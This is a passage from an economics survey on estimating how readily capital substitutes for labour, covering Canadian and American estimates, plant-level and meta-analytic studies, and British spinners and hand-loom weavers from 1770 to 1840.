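The Canadian data show the same pattern as the imaginary country. All four solutions give similar overall productivity but divide it very differently between labour and capital. The best fit is at σ = 2.215, but the observed figures are only about one and a half times as probable there as at 1.033. They are about 16 times as probable at 2.215 as at the 0.919 peak. The Canadian record therefore leans towards a σ above 1, though small changes to the method are enough to change the answer.

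One such change fixed the model's parameter for capital's normal share of income at 0.377, its average in the data. The best estimate of σ fell from 2.2 to 1.03, even though the model had already estimated the parameter at almost exactly 0.377. The other peaks ranged from 0.63 to 1.74. With a standard approximation to the production function, the best estimate was 1.19. Stewart and Li also tried simpler patterns of technical change, and those that the data did not reject gave best estimates from 1.03 to 3.46.

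The peaks near a σ of 1 arise partly because the equations break down at exactly 1, where the separate growth rates drop out. The data decisively reject a σ of exactly 1 with constant growth, which would have been a simple answer. Stewart and Li concluded that their results illustrated the theorem and did not overcome it.

They can only guess why the American data had seemed to work better. One possibility is that Canada imports many of the materials its firms use, which the model treats as part of domestic production. Another country's data might fit the system better, but the Canadian case shows that a clear estimate in one country does not establish that the method identifies σ in general. The American estimate could be right, or it could be precise only because the assumed path for *A* and *B* happens to suit the American figures.

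### What would help

More facts about technology itself could narrow the range. If σ is 0.5 in the imaginary country, capital became 29 per cent less productive, and an economist might reject that value because machines do not generally get worse. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but *A* is an average for all capital, including half-empty buildings, so it may fall even while every new machine improves. The argument also depends on the particular numbers. If output per worker had tripled instead of doubling, capital's productivity would have risen slightly even with a σ of 0.5. An assumption about *A* or *B* therefore needs evidence from outside the national accounts, such as engineers' measurements of what machines can do.

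The other remedy is to find an equivalent of the frost in the coffee market. Oberfield and Raval describe this as a change in wages or the cost of capital that is independent of the bias of technical change. If wages rose because many workers emigrated for political reasons, and not because new technology had made workers more valuable, firms' response would reflect substitution alone. Capital per worker would rise by σ per cent for each one per cent rise in *w*/*r*.

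Wage changes caused by something other than technology are hard to isolate for an entire country. Wars and mass migrations alter much else besides wages. A lasting rise in wages also gives inventors a reason to design labour-saving machines, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of research, so whatever raised wages may also alter the bias of technical change after a few years. Substitution and technical change are easier to separate when wages rise in some places but not in others that use the same technology, which is one reason economists also estimate σ by comparing countries, firms and kinds of worker.

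## What countries, firms and kinds of worker reveal about substitution

After about 1980, machinery and buildings became cheaper in most countries, but at different rates. If technology otherwise changed in similar ways everywhere, the differences between countries show how readily firms use more capital when its cost falls. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman published the best-known estimate of this kind in 2014, seeking to explain why workers' share of corporate income had fallen worldwide, from about 64 per cent in 1975 to about 59 per cent nearly four decades later.

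### Countries where capital became cheaper

When capital becomes one per cent cheaper to use, its share of income rises by σ − 1 per cent. If σ is 1.25, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of capital raises its share from 40 to about 41 per cent, because firms buy enough extra capital to raise their total spending on it. If σ is below 1, capital's share falls.

Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the labour share fell most in countries where the price of investment goods fell most, which implies a σ of about 1.25. At that value, cheaper investment goods would explain roughly half of the global fall in the labour share. The estimate uses only differences between countries, so a trend common to all of them could not have produced it.

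However, the yearly cost of using a machine depends on interest and wear as well as its price. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, argue that leaving out interest distorted the estimate. When investment goods become cheaper, consumption grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Interest rates also start high and then fall, because people who expect to be richer soon will save only if the return is higher. The cost of using capital therefore keeps falling after machine prices have levelled off. If σ is slightly above 1, the labour share keeps falling too, and an economist who tracks only prices will overestimate how strongly firms respond to them.

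Glover and Short added consumption growth to the calculation and obtained an average σ of 0.97, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1. On that estimate, cheaper investment goods would have raised the labour share slightly. The correction requires an assumption about how households value present and future consumption, and it relies on consumption data that are poor in some countries. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* adds that the result depends on which countries and years are in the sample.

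Education may also have inflated both estimates. *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2021) models an economy in which capital raises the value of skilled work more than that of unskilled work. Cheaper capital then encourages people to stay in school longer, and a better-educated workforce raises capital's share further. Ignoring schooling means attributing the whole rise to firms replacing workers, which makes the estimate of σ too high.

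### Factories in places with different wages

Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, compared factories within the United States, using a manufacturing census that covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Wages differ between local areas, while machines cost about the same everywhere. The wage differences last for decades, so plants have had time to adapt to them. If σ is 0.5, a plant in an area with 10 per cent higher wages uses about 5 per cent more capital per worker, and its capital spending is about 5 per cent lower relative to its wage bill.

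Raval estimated σ at between 0.3 and 0.5 across the censuses from 1987 to 2007. The main risk with this method is that wages may be high in some places because the plants there have better technology. Raval therefore also estimated σ using only wage differences that came from other sources. One was climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Another was the national growth of industries outside manufacturing, which pushes up wages most in places that already have many firms in those industries. These estimates ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

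Any remaining link between local wages and local technology would probably push the estimates towards 1, so it would not explain why they are so low. Comparing plants within the same firm gave higher estimates, between 0.55 and 0.65. Firms with many plants may pay similar wages in all of them, which would hide part of the response.

Studies that use other sources of variation mostly agree. Raval cites an estimate of 0.4 from changes in the cost of capital to American public companies, and a range of 0.45 to 0.65 for Spanish manufacturers. An exception is a 1995 study of American plants, which produced estimates from 0 to 2 across industries, with an average of about 1.

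### From one factory to all of manufacturing

An industry can replace workers with machines even if no single factory can. Suppose each factory needs a fixed number of workers per machine, but that number differs between factories. When wages rise, the factories that use less labour gain a cost advantage, customers switch to their products, and the industry's capital per worker rises. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy of such inflexible factories can behave as if σ were 1.

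Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured both kinds of adjustment. In their model, an industry's elasticity is a weighted average:

industry σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × reallocation elasticity.

The reallocation elasticity measures how strongly business shifts between plants when their costs change. The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their capital shares. It is 0 if all plants have the same share and 1 if every plant uses only capital or only labour. In American manufacturing, χ averages only about 0.1. In 1987 the average plant σ was 0.43 and the reallocation elasticity averaged 2.9, so

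0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68.

Shifts in spending between industries raise the figure for manufacturing as a whole to 0.72. By 2007 it had fallen to 0.54, partly because customers had become less responsive to price.

These estimates allow the bias of technical change to differ from year to year, so Oberfield and Raval could use them to explain changes in the labour share. In American manufacturing it fell from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011. With σ below 1, rising wages should have raised it. Oberfield and Raval therefore attribute the fall to biased technical change, which on its own would have cut the share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. But they use the term for anything that reduces firms' demand for labour relative to capital at given wages, including moving work abroad.

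The method relies on a model of how plants compete, although different versions of the model gave similar results. When Oberfield and Raval allowed for plants opening or closing as wages change, they put the elasticity between 0.35 and 0.65 on average. The estimates describe how firms choose among existing technologies, but a national rise in wages would give inventors a reason to develop new ones. Oberfield and Raval think this would move the long-run elasticity closer to 1 without passing it. The figures also cover only manufacturing, while most people in rich countries work in services.

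### Half a century of estimates

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 published estimates of σ from 121 studies. With each study counted equally, the average is 0.9, close to the commonly assumed value of 1. About three-quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, and 21 per cent are above 1.

Gechert and colleagues argue that selective publication inflates the average estimate. If the true σ is 0.5, about one in six small studies with a standard error (typical error from chance) of 0.5 would find a negative σ. Since a negative value makes no economic sense, researchers will probably try another method or leave the result out. An estimate of 1.2 is as far from the truth as one of −0.2, but it looks reasonable and gets published.

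If this happens often, less precise studies will report higher values, and Gechert and colleagues found that they do. In their simplest test, the typical published estimate equals 0.49 plus 0.88 times its standard error, so a study with a standard error of 0.1 would report about 0.58, and one with a standard error of 0.5 about 0.93. Their estimate without the bias is 0.49, the value for a perfectly precise study. Four more elaborate methods gave estimates between 0.43 and 0.55.

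Estimates of σ also depend on the method. Those that compare output per unit of capital with the cost of capital average 0.4, while those that compare output per worker with the wage average about 0.8. Gechert and colleagues prefer studies that use the cost of capital, and they prefer comparing industries to comparing countries, because countries differ in too many other ways. With those preferences and the correction for publication bias, their best estimate of σ is 0.3, and values above 0.6 are unlikely.

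Others may reasonably prefer different methods. The correction also removes only errors that come from selecting results, and many of the underlying studies could produce an estimate only by assuming a pattern for technical change. If those assumptions push precise and imprecise studies in the same direction, the corrected average will be wrong too. A separate survey of 77 American studies, cited by Alwyn Young, put plausible values of σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Both surveys put σ below 1, though their estimates differ.

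Estimates of substitution can depend as much on how researchers measure capital as on the statistical method. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with computing power. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when capital is measured as all the computing power used for research, but about zero when it is measured as the number of experiments on the scale of the largest current models that this power could run.

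### When capital seems to become less productive

Low estimates of σ have the awkward implication that capital has become less productive. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, calculates that in the American private sector from 1987 to 2021, capital per worker grew by 1.7 per cent a year, while wages grew by only 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of capital. If the productivity of both labour and capital was rising, σ must have been above 1.38 over that period, and above 1.72 from 2004 to 2021. If σ was 0.5, capital's productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 2021. Del Río and Rebelo likewise conclude that capital's efficiency declined in the vast majority of 29 rich countries.

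Young points out that task automation would produce the same pattern even with a low σ, so the pattern alone is not a good reason to reject one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines go from doing 40 per cent of tasks to doing 44 per cent. The same stock of capital is then spread over more tasks, so its measured productivity falls by 17 per cent, even though every machine works as well as before. Labour's measured productivity rises by 15 per cent because workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

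Young's own estimates of σ, from 61 American industries, are around 0.5. Young obtains them by assuming that the underlying shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, an assumption Young calls "heroic". In the best-fitting model, changes in who does which tasks explain most of the movement in firms' use of capital and labour, but only between a sixth and a third of overall productivity growth.

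This also casts doubt on the cross-country estimate of σ above 1. If cheaper machines lead firms to automate more tasks, capital's measured productivity will fall most in the countries where machine prices fell most. Capital's share could then rise most in those countries even with σ below 1, and a comparison based on prices would overestimate σ. Karabarbounis and Neiman considered the opposite case, in which capital's productivity grew fastest where prices fell fastest, and showed that this could not push an estimate above 1 if the true value was below 1.

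### Higher wages with a smaller labour share

Pay in the United States has risen over the long run even as the labour share has fallen. This can happen when output per hour rises enough to make up for the smaller share. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) study when automation raises pay while lowering the labour share. They prove that, with competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. The more capital an economy has, the more output it gains by using capital for more of the work.

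They then estimate that the labour share in each of twelve industrial countries is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, they estimate that a one per cent fall in the share raises wages by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The proof does not depend on identifying σ, but the historical estimates do, and they do not solve the identification problem. Autor and Kausik's estimate of 0.92 for the United States depends on assuming that σ is constant, and that overall productivity helps capital and labour equally and does not depend on the labour share. They take overall productivity from published series, which already include the gains from machines taking over tasks. This makes it easy for the model's components to add up to actual wage growth, as they do to within about 1 per cent. The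 estimated equation itself accounts for only 23 per cent of the variation it is meant to explain.

The size and direction of the effect also depend on the units used for capital. In the simplest version of the model, where σ equals 1, output per hour is overall productivity multiplied by *k*^(1 − labour share), where *k* is capital per hour worked. Suppose *k* is $200 and the labour share falls from 60 to 59 per cent while overall productivity stays fixed. Output per hour rises by about 5.4 per cent and the wage by about 3.7 per cent. If an economist records the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars and again holds overall productivity fixed, output per hour falls by about 1.6 per cent and the wage by about 3.2 per cent.

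In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, the gain from automating a task depends on the ratio of the worker's cost to the machine's, which is the same in any currency or unit. The 16 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the falling labour share has added to pay.

### Equipment, skilled workers and unskilled workers

All these estimates treat capital and labour as single categories. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, separates equipment, such as computers and machine tools, from buildings. Equipment prices have fallen much faster than building prices, so the cost of capital has fallen most in industries that rely on equipment. Capital's share also rose most in those industries, so Hubmer concludes that σ is above 1 in the average industry. Hubmer argues that economic growth has the opposite effect, raising the labour share, because richer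 households spend more of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* notes that the estimate is valid only if equipment and buildings together form a single input that substitutes for labour in general. If equipment replaces some workers and makes others more useful, as a good deal of evidence suggests, the comparison does not measure σ.

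*Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (2000), by Per Krusell and three co-authors, sets out the standard model of how equipment affects demand for skilled and unskilled workers. It treats equipment and college-educated workers as a bundle that firms combine with less educated workers. Using American data for 1963 to 1992, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 between equipment and skilled workers and 1.67 between equipment and unskilled workers. Because the first is below one and the second above one, equipment is a gross complement of skilled labour and a gross substitute for unskilled labour.

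In this model, one per cent more equipment raises skilled pay relative to unskilled pay by 0.89 per cent (1/0.67 − 1/1.67) multiplied by equipment's share of the bundle's income. If equipment receives a third of that income, the pay gap widens by about 0.3 per cent. Krusell and co-authors found that growth in equipment could explain most of the changes in the gap, including its rise in the 1980s, when the number of graduates was also growing.

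In the model, more equipment raises the unskilled wage. Leaving buildings aside, there are only two inputs, unskilled labour and the bundle, so the usual argument for two inputs applies. Equipment replaces unskilled workers only in the sense that their pay grows more slowly and their share of income falls. The form of the model guarantees that equipment raises their wage, so the estimates are not evidence that equipment has never reduced anyone's pay.

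The identification problem arises here too, because a steady rise in the productivity of skilled workers could have widened the pay gap even if equipment had no effect. Krusell and co-authors assumed that the relative productivity of the two groups had no trend. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy had already explained the pay gap for 1963 to 1987 by assuming a steady trend in the demand for skill, without measuring equipment.

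Longer records provide a partial test, since a relationship that fitted the years before 1992 by accident should break down afterwards. *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2023) extended the data to 2019. The model still tracked the pay gap closely, but by the end it predicted a labour share 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the actual one. *The Decline in Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Castex, Cho and Dechter, 2022) found that the complementarity had weakened.

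Dividing workers into two levels of education is also crude. Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, estimated a separate σ for each broad occupation and found large differences. In their model, better and cheaper equipment explains almost all of the movement of American workers between occupations from 1984 to 2015. If every occupation had the same σ, equipment would explain less than a fifth of that movement.

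### How the relationship changed around 1900

Equipment has not always favoured educated workers; nineteenth-century factories often replaced craftsmen with machines and less skilled operatives. In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz looked for the shift towards educated workers in early twentieth-century records of American manufacturing. Industries that had more capital per worker and got more of their power from purchased electricity paid their production workers substantially more between 1909 and 1929. In 1940 the same industries employed better-educated production workers.

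Goldin and Katz find that the link between capital and the pay of office and managerial staff was about as strong in 1909–19 as in the late twentieth century. They connect the early link with electric motors and a move to continuous and batch production, as in oil refining or chemicals. In such plants machines move and process the material, so firms need fewer labourers to carry it and more people who can read manuals and maintain equipment. However, their evidence comes from comparing industries, and those that adopted electricity early may have needed skilled workers for other reasons.

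Jeanne Lafortune, Ethan Lewis and José Tessada used immigration to address this weakness in *People and Machines* (2019). Between 1860 and 1930, immigrants changed the mix of skilled and less skilled workers much more in some American counties than in others. Newcomers tended to settle where people from their own country already lived, so part of the change was unrelated to local factories' technology. How capital responded to that part shows which workers capital complemented.

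Before about 1890, more capital raised the value of both skilled and less skilled workers. Around 1890, capital began to favour skilled workers much more strongly. This change helped the economy absorb the wave of less skilled immigrants that followed. Where they arrived, factories installed less of the machinery that raised demand for skilled workers, so less skilled pay fell only modestly relative to skilled pay. Lafortune and co-authors calculate that the older technology could not have absorbed the immigrants so easily.

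An elasticity of substitution describes the technology of a particular period, so neither the American estimates for 1963 to 1992 nor the plant estimates for 1987 to 2007 can show how easily a machine invented later will replace people.

### Findings that hold across methods

The best-supported finding is that σ is below 1 within factories and industries. It appears in comparisons of local wages, in studies of changes in the cost of capital and in both surveys of the literature. Estimates above 1 come mainly from comparisons based on the prices of investment goods, and changes in schooling, interest rates or automation could inflate these estimates most easily. If σ is below 1, cheaper machines alone would have raised the labour share, so its fall must have another cause, such as imports, the growing market power of firms or machines taking over tasks.

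An employer's ability to replace one group of workers depends on the task and the period. A single national elasticity averages over both, so it does not show whether machines make workers poorer.

Several kinds of evidence, from factories in 1909 to pay data from 2019, also show the difference between skilled and less skilled workers. Its direction is well supported for the twentieth century, but its strength is less certain, and it did not take the same form before 1890.

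All these elasticities compare the cost of capital with the pay of people who have jobs. If a new machine leads a firm to dismiss half its staff, the firm's capital per worker rises, and this affects the estimate in the same way whether the dismissed workers found better work the next week or never worked again.

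## British textile workers, 1770 to 1840

To find out whether displaced workers got other jobs, historians have to follow particular trades in particular places. In early industrial Britain the largest displaced group was the women who spun yarn at home. Around 1770 about 700,000 people, 8 per cent of the population, worked at spinning wheels, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*. Spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. Merchants delivered wool, cotton or flax to cottages across the country and paid for the yarn by the piece. Many women spun mainly when farms had no work for them, so the 700,000 includes many part-time workers. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) estimates that spinning provided the equivalent of more than 500,000 full-time jobs by 1750.

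Between 1760 and 1830, machines raised the output of each spinner more than a hundredfold. In an account reproduced by Fordham University, a visitor to a wool mill in 1794 watched a girl of about fourteen working a spinning jenny, a frame that spins many threads at once, and reckoned that she did the work of at least a hundred hand wheels. Cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and wool and flax followed.

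The same number of people could have kept spinning only if yarn sales had also grown a hundredfold, which they did not. In the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that a number of people equal to about 7.5 per cent of the population had to find other kinds of work.

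The new jobs were also hard for hand spinners to take. Mills in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but the early mills were beside rivers in the Peak District and south-western Lancashire, far from the spinners of East Anglia and the West Country. The mills offered little work for men, so a farm labourer's family could not easily move there. Humphries and Schneider add that many mill owners, unable to recruit families, took orphans from the parish authorities as apprentices.

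### Measuring lost work without unemployment statistics

Britain had no national unemployment figures in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources describing the work available to women. The earliest large source is the agricultural writer Arthur Young's account of three journeys around England, made about 1770. Work for women was widely available, and more than half the places for which Young gave information had spinning. Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor covered fewer places, and just a handful had little work for women or only seasonal work. Hand spinning of cotton had largely ended by then, but many women still spun wool and flax.

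The third source is a questionnaire that the Poor Law Commission sent to parishes before its 1834 report on reforming public relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Another 19 per cent reported seasonal work, though this group partly overlaps with the 34 per cent. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted.

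Arthur Young and the Commission did not cover the same places, so in a simple comparison, differences between places could look like changes over time. Schneider therefore matched the locations that appear in both. Around 1770 only one had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than 20 per cent reported seasonal work.

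The evidence for a shortage of work is stronger than the evidence for how many people had none. Young was a traveller interested in farming, and the parish officials of the 1830s were answering questions about the cost of poor relief, which gave them a reason to stress hardship. The returns also do not follow individual women. A woman of twenty in 1834 had grown up after spinning jobs disappeared from her village, so she had not lost one herself. In Küsters and Schneider's terms, this was occupational technological unemployment, which lasted about fifty years in some places, mixed with a great deal of underemployment.

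Mokyr and his co-authors concluded that the Industrial Revolution caused no large-scale technological unemployment, and the spinners are the strongest evidence against this. The disagreement is about the transition, since Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, accept that economies have created more jobs than they have lost over the last two centuries. Schneider also calls hand spinning atypical, because few technologies have raised productivity so much in a trade that employed so many people.

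### Other causes of the shortage

Humphries and Schneider note that the decline of spinning coincided with falling demand for labour in arable farming. England's population also roughly doubled between 1770 and the 1830s, so a village needed many more jobs to keep the same proportion of women in work. These changes would have left women short of work in 1834 even without the spinning jenny. Comparing places that had depended on spinning with similar farming villages that had not could help separate the causes. If farming and population growth were the only causes, the two groups should have fared about equally badly.

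The trade was also moving within Britain. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports complaints about spinners' pay as early as 1784 and says the worst distress was in districts the trade was leaving, such as the eastern counties. Pay there had fallen to 4 pence a day, from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier. The book also cites a shortage of wool in the 1790s as a cause. Relocation and the wool shortage could explain a bad decade in Norfolk or Suffolk, but not why spinning had vanished from all of Schneider's matched places by the 1830s.

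In *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, Humphries and Schneider (2021) argue that hand spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen substantially. This timing conflicts with some scholars' claim that women were not unemployed but chose to give up paid work as their husbands earned more. The fall in spinners' pay is also evidence against that claim, because merchants would have had to offer more to keep women who were leaving by choice. Families also turned to poor relief in growing numbers, which is hard to reconcile with a choice to live more comfortably on one wage.

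Women in other circumstances may still have gained. Ivy Pinchbeck, in *Women Workers and the Industrial Revolution*, concluded that industrialisation improved women's social and economic position on the whole, despite the distress. A single woman near a cotton mill could earn more than her mother had at the spinning wheel. The economic historian Joyce Burnette reports that London households paid a washerwoman 2 shillings and 6 pence a day, compared with the typical 8 pence for a woman's day of farm work, although a day's washing could last 20 hours. A labourer's wife in a Suffolk village could seldom take either job.

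### How cheap yarn enriched the weavers

Some of the displaced women took up the hand loom, as Time notes in an article on women cotton workers, while cheap yarn was raising weavers' pay. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, explains the effect by treating a weaver's pay as what remains after the other costs of the cloth:

weekly pay = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and profit) × pieces woven per week.

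Machines made yarn cheaper, which widened the gap between the price of cloth and the cost of its yarn. Manufacturers then competed for weavers, and much of the gap went into weavers' pay. In Allen's figures for a standard cotton cloth between 1800 and 1817, a piece sold for 300 pence and used about 189 pence of yarn, which left 111 pence for the weaver and the manufacturer.

Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. From 1793 to 1817 that ratio was on average 93 per cent higher, so weavers earned roughly a third more than building labourers (0.7 × 1.93 = 1.35). The number of hand-loom weavers in cotton rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820.

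The power loom lowered hand weavers' pay by lowering the price of cloth. Suppose the price of Allen's piece of cloth falls from 300 pence to 250 while the cost of yarn stays the same. The price falls by a sixth, but the amount left for the weaver and the manufacturer falls by 45 per cent, from 111 pence to 61. Hand weavers could not make up the loss by working faster, because good ones were already weaving about as fast as was possible by hand.

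### High pay and the invention of the power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity helped bring about the power loom that ruined them. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the project without producing a profitable machine. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a design he patented in 1802. His loom passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, against 65 for a good hand weaver.

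Horrocks's loom could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half, and because they paid the women who worked it less than hand weavers earned. A new dressing machine, which stiffened the yarn before it went onto the loom, let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. Allen calculates that, with the dressing machine, a power loom could undercut hand-woven cloth once it reached 33 passes of the shuttle a minute, just below the speed Horrocks achieved.

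Allen then asks what would have happened if weavers had gone on earning 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Hand-woven cloth would have sold for 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to undercut that price. Looms did not reach that speed until about 1820, after years of improvement in working factories. If weavers' pay had been that low, someone would have had to finance those improvements with no sales, and Allen thinks the power loom might never have appeared.

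That last step goes further than the calculation allows, because an inventor with more patience or money could have closed the gap later. Allen's other evidence comes from Ulster, where wages were lower. Weavers there still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although the cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave it. Manufacturers began to install power looms after the Famine reduced the number of workers and wages rose. The timing fits Allen's argument about wages, although the Famine changed much else in Ireland and a study he cites found that the linen looms also needed further technical adjustment.

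In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, inventors turn to automation when labour is expensive. Allen uses the same argument to explain the spinning machines, on weaker evidence. Humphries and Schneider found in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that spinners' wages were low and did not rise. Allen replied in *Spinning their Wheels* that their records do not include the hours spinners worked, so the cost of an hour of spinning cannot be calculated from them.

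### What pooled figures would have shown

The table gives Allen's estimates of the number of hand-loom weavers, the number of power looms and the share of cotton cloth woven by power. The last column adds the weavers who worked power looms, assuming each minded two looms, but leaves out their assistants.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power (%) | Weavers of both kinds, approximately |
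|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | 0 | 0 | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0 | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1 | 209,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10 | 247,000 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55 | 277,000 |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95 | 173,000 |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100 | 210,000 |

Between 1780 and 1860, machinery spread through the cotton industry while the total number of weavers grew almost sixfold, so an economist who had figures for only those two years might conclude that machines and weavers were complements. An economist comparing 1820 with 1845 might conclude the opposite, because the total fell by about 30 per cent. The number of hand-loom weavers alone was 62 per cent higher in 1845 than in 1780, although their trade was by then collapsing.

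The totals also don't show how the makeup of the workforce changed. A man at a hand loom in 1815 and a woman minding two power looms in 1845 each count as one weaver, so her job offsets the loss of his in the totals. Acemoglu and Johnson focus on the artisans, describing how a smaller number of factory workers displaced several hundred thousand skilled and well-paid weavers.

Spinning machines raised the value of an hour of hand-loom weaving and power looms lowered it, and manufacturers were installing both from about 1803 to the 1840s. A single elasticity for "textile machinery" over the whole period would average these effects and describe neither machine. To estimate each effect, an economist would have to record the two kinds of capital separately, and would need to know in advance that the distinction mattered.

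The table also makes it harder to date the fall in weavers' pay. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the halving of weavers' real wages between 1806 and 1820 to automation, but power looms wove only 1 per cent of cotton cloth in 1812 and 10 per cent in 1820. The number of hand-loom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, so competition among them probably caused much of the fall, along with the disruption of trade during and after the war with France. Allen places the collapse of pay mainly in the 1820s, when the power loom is a far more plausible cause. If he is right, power looms were only beginning to lower weavers' pay when Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in 1821.

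Hand-loom weavers' pay fell well before their numbers did. Between 1820 and 1832 the share of cloth woven by power rose from 10 to 55 per cent, yet the number of hand-loom weavers fell by only about 5 per cent. Between 1835 and 1845 it fell from 188,000 to 60,000, but Allen's figures do not show how many weavers changed trade, died or retired without successors. In English bootmaking, which mechanised later in the century, the fall came mainly from young men not entering the trade, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026).

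### Did wages stagnate?

Allen called the period from about 1790 to 1840 *Engels' pause*, when British output grew but working-class wages barely did. Friedrich Engels had described the condition of English workers at the end of this period, in 1845. Economic historians long relied on figures in which output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12 per cent. If those figures were right, the labour share would have fallen by nearly a quarter, for instance from 60 to 46 per cent.

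Newer estimates show a smaller gap between wage growth and productivity growth. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours new technology, reports calculations by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in which wages rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by 16 per cent from 1770 to 1820. A labour share of 60 per cent would then have fallen only to about 58 per cent. On this account, workers gained little mainly because productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year until 1830. However, the older and newer estimates cover different years, and Crafts's comparison ends just before the power loom spread.

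Much of the dispute is about what to measure. A family's standard of living depends on the price of what it buys, which was mostly food, while the labour share depends on the price of what workers produce. When war and tariffs made bread expensive, a wage bought less even though it cost the employer as much as before. Some historians compare output with annual earnings, and others compare it with daily pay. People worked more days a year as industry grew, so their annual earnings kept closer pace with output, but they had less leisure.

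Population growth could explain the stagnant wages even without machines. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, find that changes in population strongly influenced English real wages between 1250 and 1870. They estimate that productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The population doubled in sixty years, which could easily have offset the effect of such slow productivity growth on wages, whatever machines did to the demand for labour.

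The averages also combine groups that fared very differently. In Lancashire, the real earnings of building labourers rose steadily, those of farm labourers changed little, and those of hand-loom weavers rose sharply and then collapsed. By mid-century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver, although their earnings had started at similar levels. Allen concludes that the debate over living standards is really about the destruction of hand weaving and other hand trades. He presumes that new and more productive jobs brought the later rise in wages, as in the race between automation and new tasks, but does not test this.

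A series of men's wages omits the earnings women lost, so it makes many families look better off than they were. Suppose a labourer's wife and children had earned 30 per cent of the household's income by spinning, as some estimates suggest for poorer families. If that income disappeared and his own wage rose by 12 per cent, the household would be about 22 per cent poorer (0.7 × 1.12 = 0.78). In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein counted the earnings of both men and women and adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Schneider's 2023 working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, adds that the loss of spinning probably hit some families much harder than others, depending on who was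 in the household and what other work was available locally.

### Luddites and threshing machines

Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed taxing them, which may have been the first proposal for a tax on automation. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year but took no action against the machines. The best-known machine-breakers, the Luddites, were active mainly between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they smashed knitting frames that employers used to make cheap, shoddy stockings, often with untrained labour. In Yorkshire the craftsmen who finished woollen cloth attacked machines that did their job. In Lancashire crowds attacked power looms in 1812, the year Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime.

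Power looms wove 1 per cent of cotton cloth, so they cannot have caused much of Lancashire's hardship in 1812. War had closed export markets, and food was expensive. The attacks on machines show what workers feared, and perhaps that they foresaw what the loom would do, but are poor evidence of how many people machines had already put out of work.

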